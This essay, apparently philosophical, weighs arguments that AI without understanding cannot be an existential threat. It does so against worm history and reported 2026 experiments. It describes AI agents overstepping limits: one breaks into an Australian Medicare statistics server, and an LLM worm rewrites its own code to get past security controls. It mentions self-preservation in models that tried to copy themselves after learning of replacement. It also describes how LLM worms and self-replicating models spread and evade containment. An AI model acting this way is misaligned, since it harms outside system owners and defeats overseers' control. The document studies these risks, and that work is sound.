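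In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström gives a similar example from chess. A program can adjust how it values positions by playing many games against itself, and it may come to favor putting both its rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. Häggström is willing to say, for the sake of argument, that the program has only a "z-desire" to do this, which works like a desire but involves no experience, but the program would place its rooks the same way in either case.

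### How well the reply fits each case

The Morris worm is an especially good test because Morris had foreseen the danger. He built in a check to stop copies from piling up on the same computer, but misjudged how far he could safely weaken it. NotPetya's makers also understood the risk and tried to limit their worm, but it spread beyond Ukraine anyway.

WannaCry is less helpful to the reply. The NSA's analysts presumably did not intend their work to lock up hospital computers, but the people who released the worm intended to encrypt strangers' files. Defenders of the unintended-harm version can reasonably leave WannaCry out, because it is enough that someone intended the harm.

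The reply that understanding supplied in advance may not cover what happens later is also harder to apply to feeds, because readers supply their understanding as they go. Facebook's managers also knew about some of the harm by 2020 and could have acted on it. The better argument about feeds is that spreading understanding across millions of people, each of whom sees a small part of the system, may leave nobody in control of the result.

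The reply that people did not supply the understanding holds almost entirely for the pricing programs, since nobody had worked out the strategy they learned. But they learned it in a simulation, so no customer paid the higher prices.

The objection is partly right about worms. Someone had to find the flaw that each worm used, and Slammer could not have found another if every owner had installed Microsoft's fix. NotPetya could also spread by taking passwords from the memory of infected computers and using them to enter others, including some that had the fix, but people had written that method into the worm too. When the methods in an unchanging program stop working, only people can supply new ones. Critics can therefore defend the pursuit version well against the evidence from worms, though this defense would not cover programs that find their own methods of attack.

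### When the objection becomes trivial

Critics of AI risk sometimes make the broader claim that AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, malice or poor regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Argument from Human Frailty in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. If the argument is right, people can deal with the threat by correcting those failings and have little need to study scenarios in which an AI takes over.

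Swoboda and colleagues offer a possible counterexample. Several groups of researchers might work separately, none doing anything unwise, and their results might become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender could answer that combining the results without enough care is itself a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues reply that, by that standard, every harm from any technology comes from a human failing if one looks back far enough, so the claim becomes trivially true and doesn't help predict which dangers to expect.

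The objection about borrowed understanding has the same problem. EternalBlue's history involved the engineers of an old file-sharing system, the NSA's analysts, the thieves, the makers of the worms and the owners who had not updated their computers. A history like that always includes some human understanding. If "by itself" means that no person's understanding contributed at any stage, no machine will ever do anything by itself. The grounding requirement would then still be true even if an AI escaped its developers' control and killed millions of people.

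Swoboda and colleagues grant that the Argument from Human Frailty contains an important truth, because people can reduce many serious risks by correcting ordinary failings. Microsoft, for example, had released its fix for EternalBlue two months before WannaCry. But learning which failings matter most may require studying how an AI could get out of control.

### What AI systems take from people

The objection is even less reassuring when applied to AI. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, including explanations of software flaws, markets and ways to persuade people. Companies then connect the models to web browsers, programming tools and payment systems that people have built. Floridi's (2023) paper on ChatGPT and other language models is titled *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*.

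The critics could say that a program is dangerous when it draws on understanding that people have supplied, but current AI systems have far more of it to draw on than any worm had. If they say instead that only a machine's own understanding counts, they must accept that the worms did their damage without any.

The critics would do better to answer that borrowed understanding works only in situations like the ones its suppliers had in mind. Jaeger's argument about large worlds supports this. If he is right, an AI might draw on everything people have written about computer networks and still fail on a new one. This is a claim about what AI systems can do, so experiments can test it without settling whether the understanding is really the machine's own.

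### Capability in a combination of people and AI

If people can supply the understanding a machine lacks, they can also do so deliberately, to cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's account of AI risk concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. But a catastrophe may not require one machine to have all three properties, because a person could provide the planning and the understanding of power while an AI provided the capability.

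Bostrom imagines an AI that turns everything into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them. Someone who wanted power could instead use a machine that is extraordinarily good at the tasks it receives but makes no long-term plans. That person could break a plan into steps, make the important decisions, hide the machine's work and add more copies as the plan succeeded. Everyone else could lose control of their future just as permanently as in Bostrom's example.

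Searle could accept all of this, because the argument describes misuse and he never denied that a conscious mind could program robots to kill. He did reject the idea that a man and his rule book could together understand Chinese if the man did not. But the argument about combinations doesn't depend on that idea, because the person in the combination already understands the plan.

So the argument does not refute Searle, but it affects how much his view should reassure us. Harm directed by people requires less of the AI than Carlsmith's scenario does, so the danger could arrive sooner. But one person can direct only a limited number of machines, and police and governments have long experience of stopping people.

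A survey about worms gives some idea of how much difference AI could make. In 2025 and early 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage during 2026. The typical estimate roughly tripled under the assumption that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop exploits like EternalBlue within three months. The worms in question could not change their own code after release, so people would still choose the target and AI would only help them build the worm.

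At most 21 people answered, so the figure is very rough. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved much better at developing exploits than the AI available during the survey.

Misuse can also cause more harm than the person responsible intended, even when that person supplied all the malice. Someone who uses a capable AI to attack one country might damage many others, as NotPetya's makers did.

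## What stopped these systems, and what changes when the program can adapt?

None of the worms or trading programs described so far found a new way to continue once people had blocked the old one. This is the best evidence for the pursuit version of the grounding requirement, the claim that a system needs grounded understanding to persist against obstacles. In 2026, however, researchers tested programs that can look for another way when one is blocked, and some found a way to continue.

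### How people stopped the fixed programs

Slammer was easy to block once people had noticed it. Every copy went to the same port, the number that identifies which program should receive the data, and little important traffic used that port. Within an hour, many sites were discarding everything sent to it. Moore and colleagues point out that this was close to an ideal case. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, filters could have done more harm than the worm.

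The filters relieved the congestion because Slammer's copies kept sending the same packet to the same port, but they protected hardly any machines, since the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. Moore and colleagues note that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped scanning after ten minutes and stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. People would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack. An author could write that behavior into a fixed program, so some of Slammer's weakness came from poor design rather than a lack of understanding.

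WannaCry stopped because of a check in its own code. Each new copy first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins registered the address to track the worm, without realizing that this would shut down every new copy that could reach it. A person whose plan had failed this way would have removed the check, but WannaCry could not change its own code.

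Over the longer term, better patching and email filtering made large worms rarer. According to Halstead and Righetti, between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, whereas states carried out the recent major attacks.

Markets added barriers too. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges introduced limits that block trades in a stock at prices too far from its recent average and pause trading if the price stays at the limit. In November 2010, the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The rule was in force when Knight lost its money, but Knight's checks were inadequate. A working check between Power Peg and the exchanges would have ended the episode early, because Power Peg had no other way to send an order.

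These endings fit the pursuit version but don't show that it is true. The programs lacked grounded understanding, but they also lacked something simpler, a procedure for working out new methods. Either could explain why they failed. To tell which, researchers would need a program that can work out new methods but has no body and, in Searle's view, no understanding.

### A worm that writes its own attacks

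*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that comes close. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm around a large language model and released it on an isolated network.

A traditional worm uses encoded logic, meaning its author works out the attack in advance. The attack fails if the target differs from what the author assumed. A worm that uses generated logic adapts to each target. It examines the target first, and its language model then writes an attack to suit what it found. If the attack fails, the model can revise it based on what happened.

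The researchers used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without retraining it. It was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of processor that most AI models need. They connected it to a harness, software that gives the model information and carries out its decisions. The harness repeatedly prompted the model to propose a plan, compare it with earlier failures, take one action, summarize the result and judge whether it was making progress.

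The test network had 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The researchers gave each at least one known weakness. Some were documented flaws in particular software, including the one that EternalBlue exploits. Others were common mistakes that can take a different form on every machine, such as leaving a default password in place. The worm started with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses.

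The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help.

| Stage reached | Average number of machines | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

(The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 as a share of 31.3, not of 33.)

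Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had identified the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but made a mistake in the code, such as mismatched quotation marks. After a failure, the worm tried again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of three attempts on a machine would succeed 1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82 percent of the time, and at least one of five would succeed 94 percent of the time. The worm did worse than that over a week, so some machines must have been much harder for it to take over than others.

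Averaged across machines, the worm succeeded about as often against common mistakes (55 percent) as against documented flaws (52 percent). This is good evidence of adaptation, because documented flaws often come with published attack code that the model can adjust, but it had to construct the attack itself when a mistake was specific to one machine.

The researchers also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness gave the worm public information about the flaws, including attack instructions for two of the machines, so the worm did not discover them itself. The test therefore shows that the worm can turn a new written description into a working attack, which no fixed worm could do.

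Several times, the worm also rewrote parts of its own code after an attempt failed, though nobody had instructed it to. Sometimes it did this to get past security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers therefore relied only on containment that operated outside the machines the worm could control.

### Much slower than Slammer, but harder to patch

Guan and colleagues report that the worm took about five days to reach half of the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Slammer, which at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, would go from one machine to sixteen in 34 seconds. The new worm took more than 12,000 times as long to reach about as many machines. Its growth was roughly linear at first rather than exponential, and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained.

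A real outbreak might be even slower, because the worm would have to capture its own GPUs. In the main experiment, every copy used a shared pool that the researchers provided. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm set up its language model and started a working copy in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

This slowness gives defenders an advantage, because people would have days to notice the new worm and respond. Moore and colleagues concluded that no administrator could react to a worm as fast as Slammer, so defenses against one would have to be automatic.

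But defenders would find it harder to choose a response. Slammer's victims all had the same flaw, so one patch could protect every machine and one filter could block every copy. On the test network, patching one flaw would have protected only the machines where that flaw was the only way in. Surviving copies could also attack a repaired machine again through any other weakness. Because the worm runs its model on captured machines, no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

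Broader defenses would still help. An organization can divide its network so that a captured machine can reach only a few others, or require fresh permission for every connection. It can also watch for unusual behavior. Guan and colleagues deliberately omitted anything that would help the worm hide, and it left clear traces, such as reusing the same passwords on many machines. They warn that a future attacker could have the model work on hiding the worm too.

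The experiment made conditions easy for the worm. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and the network had no antivirus software or security staff. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether a program can cope with varied conditions, but not of whether it can overcome defences.

### Other tests in 2026

As recently as 2025, the evidence had favored the critics. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the separate skills a model would need to copy itself and survive. They found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many of the individual tests and were improving rapidly.

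A year later, models could do the whole sequence on easy targets. The nonprofit Palisade Research told models to break into a server and install a working copy of a language model there (Air, Volkov et al., 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task.

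Because their makers keep the weights private, larger commercial models could not copy themselves and installed an open-weight model instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, compared with 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new machine had a different flaw. The researchers gave the model one prompt, which contained no attack code, and did not intervene again. At the success rate from the earlier test, three steps in a row would work only about once in 27 tries, so the demonstration shows only that such a chain is possible.

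Air and colleagues also noticed that some models downloaded the open-weight model from a public website instead of copying it from the previous machine, though nobody had suggested this. It is a small example of a program finding its own route to a goal that people had set.

In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from spreading among much cheaper devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. No central switch could stop such a program, and unlike older malware, it could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made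 mistakes when combining them.

GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that in one of these tests, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The devices had an unprotected entry point, so the researchers treated the result as an upper limit. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) also notes that the tests removed some security steps.

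A worm of this kind would be very slow. Saxton reports that the researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 43 minutes per thousand tokens. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, a worm would need about seven weeks to grow from one device to 75,000.

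All these tests used weaknesses that the researchers had planted or left open. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no intentional way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

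According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

| Test | Did the AI spread copies? | Did it find a way in that nobody had arranged? | Did people try to stop it? |
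|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Air and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou and Freeman | Yes, in simplified tests | No | No |
| AISI | Not tested | Yes | No |

The last column shows the main gap in the evidence. People usually stop worms by deliberately changing the conditions, and none of these programs had to deal with such changes.

### Whether this matters outside the laboratory

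Several experts doubt that self-copying AI is an urgent danger. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes two of them on the Palisade study. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the work "a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling." Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, called it a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks.

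Their practical objection is that such a large model would be hard to spread unnoticed. The model in the study was about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as large as Slammer. One copy would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, and that much traffic would be conspicuous on a monitored network. Watkins thought criminals who use AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic worry than a powerful model moving freely across the internet.

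The size objection is strong against the largest models but weaker against other designs. In Guan and colleagues' worm, machines without a GPU sent their queries to captured machines that had one, so most machines never needed a copy of the model. Zhou and Freeman's warning is about models small enough to run on cheap devices.

David Lie, a computer security professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in Guan and colleagues' study, called it a "wake-up call" in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026). He added that AI can also help people find and fix weaknesses before a worm reaches them. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on how quickly computer owners install the fixes, and in 2017 many had still not installed one after two months.

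Some harm has already reached people outside the laboratory. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access and found three incidents that affected outsiders. It later found a fourth. The incidents were rare and did not involve worms, but they show that a model under test can affect systems its developers never meant it to reach.

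### A dilemma for the critics

The models in these experiments changed their methods to suit machines that nobody had described to them. They did this even though they learned mainly from text, have no bodies, do not have to keep themselves alive, and are not conscious by Searle's account.

Critics can explain this by saying that training on text gave the models enough grounded understanding to adapt. The pursuit version may then still be true, but it is no longer reassuring, because anyone can download a program with the understanding it requires. If critics say instead that the models understand nothing, then the pursuit version is wrong that a program needs understanding to keep pursuing a goal through changing conditions.

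Searle's Chinese room argument commits him to the second answer. He could still reply that people supplied the motive, since the researchers told the models to spread. That is true, and Air and colleagues say they measured whether models can copy themselves, not whether they are inclined to. They do cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server after learning that they would be replaced. But Searle's reply would defend only the claim that machines will not take up a harmful goal by themselves, while the pursuit version is about whether a program can keep pursuing a goal, wherever the goal came from.

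Brooks could accept the first answer more easily. But these results came within twelve years, so he would then have to revise his forecast of centuries of work, at least for computer networks.

The critics' best answer starts with Guan and colleagues' own conclusion that the harness's design limits such a worm more than the model's ability does. People divided the attack into eight stages, wrote a library of advice and built tools for installing new copies. On its own, the model tended to persist with plans that had already failed, so the harness forced it to try something else. A real motive is supposed to make a system look for another way when the first is blocked, but here people had partly written that behaviour in as a rule.

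This is a good objection to treating the worm as the work of a language model alone. But the rule only made the model change its plan, and the model still had to come up with the new one. Better models also seem to need less help. Air and colleagues used a much simpler harness and kept it the same for all the Claude models they compared, so the rise from 6 to 81 percent came from the models.

The critics have a better answer in Jaeger's distinction between small and large worlds. Computer networks are unusually well suited to a program that learned from text, because people designed every part of them and documented most of it, and a failed command often produces a written error message. A model that can break into 20 unfamiliar computers might still be unable to cope in an unfamiliar kitchen. This answer is consistent with all the experiments, but it makes the critics' claim much weaker.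 They would be saying only that a program without grounded understanding cannot adapt outside the kinds of places that people have built for computers and described in writing, rather than that it cannot adapt at all.

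## Where does the comparison with advanced AI break down?

An existential catastrophe, as philosophers usually define it, kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently unable to recover. The worms, trading programs and feeds did far less harm than that. NotPetya's cost, on the order of $10 billion, was about 1/8,000 of world output in 2017, and even the $100 billion worst case would have been about 1/800. Maersk rebuilt its network with help from a server that had survived in Ghana, and the E-mini regained nearly all its value within half an hour. Unlike these losses, the killings in Myanmar cannot be undone, but nobody knows how much Facebook's ranking contributed to them.

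### What the old programs could not do

People could recover partly because each program acted on only one kind of system. Slammer could infect only computers with a particular database flaw, Power Peg could only send orders for shares, and a feed can only choose which posts people see. Someone who wanted to stop a worm could unplug a cable, phone a colleague or restore a backup, and the worm could not interfere.

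None of the fixed programs planned several steps ahead. The AI in Bostrom's scenario works out that people may try to stop it and acts before they do, whereas WannaCry could not take account of the kill switch in its own code. Bostrom's AI would also have to handle unfamiliar physical objects, which none of the programs did.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, offer a more systematic way to judge what such cases can show. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, and take no position on whether it is true. The argument they analyze has four steps:

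1. People cannot fully specify what they value.
2. A badly specified goal gives a machine reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill people, who depend on those surroundings.
4. A sufficiently powerful machine would get around any restrictions that people placed on it.

A model can test an argument only if it includes what the argument is about. For example, a model in which the Moon stands still can't be used to find out whether the Moon's motion will make a rocket miss it. By the same reasoning, Kovarik and colleagues require a model of extinction risk to include an outcome that represents extinction and to let the machine take apart almost anything around it. The model must also offer some way around restrictions, such as making copies, and it can't treat human welfare as a simple built-in quantity.

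None of these cases combines powerful optimization with the freedom to use it on the world at large. In the pricing experiments' simulated market, the customers are just a demand formula, the programs can change only prices, and the worst possible outcome is an expensive product. The worms operated in the real world, where more actions and worse outcomes are possible, but they hardly optimized anything. Recommender feeds come closest because they optimize strongly and affect real people, but they can only rearrange posts.

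### A sample made of disasters

People remember Slammer and Knight Capital because they went wrong. A list of major worms leaves out the ones that failed, and nobody writes a report when a broker installs new code successfully. If Halstead and Righetti's seventeen major worms were the worst of 1,000 released worms, about one in 60 became major. If they were the worst of 100,000, about one in 6,000 did.

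Famous cases can refute the claim that software without understanding is incapable of great harm. But they don't show how often such software causes harm, so they aren't enough to establish that disasters are likely.

The record of software disasters also could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it. Kovarik and colleagues point out that people should not test by experiment whether AI might cause one, either. Humanity's survival of every software disaster so far is therefore weak evidence about machines with very different abilities.

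### What advanced AI can do that worms could not

Advanced AI lacks many of the limits that made the old programs easy to stop. A program that can plan may prepare for a patch before anyone installs it. A language model can write code, read an error message and compose an email, so a barrier that stops it in one system may not stop it in another. Unlike Slammer, it could also read an administrator's messages and reply with a convincing lie. The adaptive worms of 2026 already changed their methods to suit each machine, though nobody was trying to stop them.

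Advanced AI may also understand what it is doing. If so, it would meet the grounding requirement, which would then give no reason to think it safe. To reassure anyone about future AI, critics also need to show that it will not acquire this understanding, which is why Brooks's forecast that this will take centuries matters so much to his case.

A machine that understands what people mean could be safer in some ways, since it is less likely to misread an instruction. But it would also be better able to deceive them.

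### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent used some of these abilities outside a test network. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, and OpenAI had asked this one to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

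OpenAI later told the Australian government that its model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. The model read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had tried different techniques to get the information it wanted (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

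The harm from the breach was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, not individual records (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way back in. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. But *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes other incidents that involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical."

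In the break-in, the Medicare agent was working on its task and used a method that, as far as the published accounts show, nobody had asked for. Power Peg, by contrast, caused harm because its code was broken. The agent is more like the pricing programs, which found a strategy that nobody wrote, except that its target was a real government server. When the agent was denied access to one data source, it went to another, which a fixed worm could have done only if its author had planned for it.

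This is modest evidence against the pursuit version of the requirement. It would be stronger if someone had noticed the break-in and tried to stop it. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not email the agency that runs the site until September 10. The agency then overlooked the email for almost 36 hours. Network operators noticed the congestion from Slammer within minutes, but a program that does no visible damage may finish before anyone notices it.

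### Desires that are not real

Searle would say that the Medicare agent never wanted the statistics. Häggström grants for the sake of argument that no computer has real beliefs or desires, but argues that the danger remains.

Häggström's argument begins with Searle's admission that a computer program could in principle duplicate all the outward behavior of a human brain. Suppose engineers make such a duplicate of a particular woman. She can believe that Manchester United will win the league next year, or want to wipe out humanity. If the duplicate behaves as she does, it must have internal states that affect its behavior in the same way her beliefs and desires affect hers. Häggström calls these states z-beliefs and z-desires. The "z" stands for zombie, the philosophers' name for a being that acts like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

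The duplicate can therefore form a z-desire to wipe out humanity, and it will act on it just as the woman would act on her desire. Searle has to accept this or withdraw his admission.

Häggström uses the chess program as an example for readers who find a copied brain too far-fetched. The program scores each position it might reach. As it tunes its scoring by playing against itself, it may come to favor having both rooks on the c-file, one of the board's eight columns, when the pawns form a certain pattern.

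Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chess program can either win material worth 0.3 of a pawn or put both rooks on the c-file. If the program initially assigns the rook placement a value of 0, it takes the material. If tuning raises that value to 0.4, it moves the rooks, although no programmer told it to. As Häggström argues in calling the z prefix "utterly inconsequential," the program makes the same choice whether or not it really wants anything.

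If a chess program can form a z-desire about rooks, he then asks, why couldn't a superintelligent machine that wants to make paperclips form one to remove the people in its way?

This is a very good reply to Searle, whose argument needs the lack of real motives to make a difference to what machines do. It is less effective against other critics, such as Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that anyone could build the duplicate brain. The chess program exists, but it forms its z-desire inside a game whose pieces, moves and goal people have defined. A machine that set out to remove humanity would have to work out for itself what mattered in a world nobody had defined for it.

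### Whether a z-desire needs a body

A critic such as Jaeger could therefore reply that no working equivalent of understanding is possible without a body, at least outside small worlds like chess. A living thing has to pick out the few facts that matter from countless others, and it can do this because some help it survive and others could kill it. A machine with nothing at stake would have no such basis for choosing. On this view, adding the "z" does change the behavior, because the machine would fail where a living thing would cope.

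Müller and Cannon (2021) write in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a chess program knows nothing about the world beyond the board, or even about the computer it runs on. Yet in a well-known story about AI risk, a chess computer realizes that it would win more games if it controlled the electricity supply. Someone who tells this story has to explain how the program came to consider electricity.

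The claim about bodies, unlike Searle's claim about real motives, predicts what machines will fail to do, so researchers could test it. They could take a program trained mainly on text and let it control cameras and mechanical arms in a workshop that nobody had described to it. Its goal might be to keep the building warm all winter. The researchers would change the conditions without warning, cut off one source of fuel after another, and send people in to obstruct it. Other people would attempt the same task by remote control, with the same cameras and arms.

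If the program succeeded about as often as the people did, it would have a working equivalent of understanding, whether or not it experienced anything. If each new model got much better at breaking into computers but hardly improved in the workshop, that would support the critics' view. A failure would not prove that every later machine would fail too.

The critics would also have to decide in advance whether cameras and arms count as a body. Brooks might say they do, and then a success would suggest that engineers can supply the missing body fairly easily. Jaeger could not explain a success this way, because attaching an arm to a computer does not make it alive.

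### Two senses of "intelligence"

A machine could be capable enough to be dangerous and still be harmless if it gave up bad goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Müller and Cannon give the most careful argument in this direction. They summarize the usual case for existential risk as two premises and a conclusion:

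1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities, which includes thinking about what is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

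Müller and Cannon also don't think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout would save the argument. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a machine with much greater abilities should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because the machine may never consider anything beyond the task it was given. A machine that can realize it won't win at the board game Go if someone turns it off is already reasoning about more than the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

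Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would judge any other goal by the standard of its present one. A machine built to maximize paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, and would nearly always keep its present goal.

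The exceptions are strange, such as one in which Häggström imagines a more powerful AI ordering the paperclip machine to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. The more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine obeys. The machine obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

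*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, uses situations like this to distinguish two forms of the second premise. The strong form, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, is false. The examples do not refute the weak form, that almost any such combination is possible in at least some environments.

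Häggström's reply depends on the machine having a single final goal that settles every question about its other goals. People don't seem to have such a goal, and he admits it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. A machine trained on human writing might not have one either. He also leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover and follow.

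Being able to reflect on a goal does not guarantee a good result, since some people reflect on their goals and still do terrible things. Müller and Cannon themselves say that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction, perhaps without harm to anyone, would be ethically best. To make their argument reassuring, they would have to show that reflection usually leads machines to goals that people could accept.

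This reply defends only the claim that a very intelligent machine could have a harmful goal, so those who warn about AI still have to show that this is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for treating the possibility as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. The usual argument for likelihood relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and protect itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defenses of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would seek power over humanity.

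The worms and trading programs don't show whether advanced AI would seek resources or access as a step toward other goals. Worms spread because people programmed them to, and the trading program Power Peg built up a huge position without having that as a goal. The Medicare agent did gain access to a computer as a step toward something else, but it took only the access it used for one task.

Müller and Cannon argue against the idea that a superintelligent machine would keep a foolish goal. Their argument does not show that AI is safe in general, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

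### Many small harms instead of one large one

Civilization might also collapse without any such machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual scenario, a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent AI, decisive risk. Under accumulative risk, many limited AI systems each do some damage and together gradually weaken institutions, until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. No single system has to understand or pursue anything. The grounding requirement is about what one system can do by itself, so it could be true and still offer no protection against accumulative risk.

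A small invented model shows what the accumulative route needs. Let *D* be the damage to a country's institutions, from 0 for none to 100 for total collapse. New disruptions add *s* points a year. Healthy institutions repair 20 percent of the damage a year, but repair slows as the damage grows:

*dD/dt* = *s* − 0.2*D*(1 − *D*/100).

| New damage per year (*s*) | Level at which damage settles | Sudden extra damage needed for collapse |
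|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 89 |
| 2 points | 11 | 77 |
| 4 points | 28 | 45 |
| More than 5 points | It never settles | None |

At 2 points a year, the institutions survive a sudden shock of 50 points and slowly recover, but at 4 points a year the same shock destroys them. Someone watching the damage hold steady at 28 might not see how small a shock would now be enough to destroy the institutions.

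The danger in this model comes entirely from the assumption that damage slows repair. If institutions always repaired 20 percent of the damage each year, 4 points of new damage a year would leave *D* at 20, and *D* would return to 20 after any shock short of total collapse. So the main question about accumulative risk is whether AI systems weaken people's ability to repair harm, not just whether they cause a lot of it.

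Markets give little support to the idea that damage makes repair harder, since exchanges and regulators responded to the flash crash by adding safeguards. Markets are better evidence that trouble can spread, as it did when the fall in futures reached individual stocks. NotPetya is a clearer example of this, because it went from a Ukrainian accounting program to ports and drug companies around the world.

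Feeds are a more plausible source of accumulative risk, because people rely on news and political debate to notice problems and agree on what to do about them. A feed that damaged either would make problems harder to fix. But the experiments on X and Facebook gave mixed results on whether feeds have lasting effects, and none measured whether a society had become worse at solving its problems.

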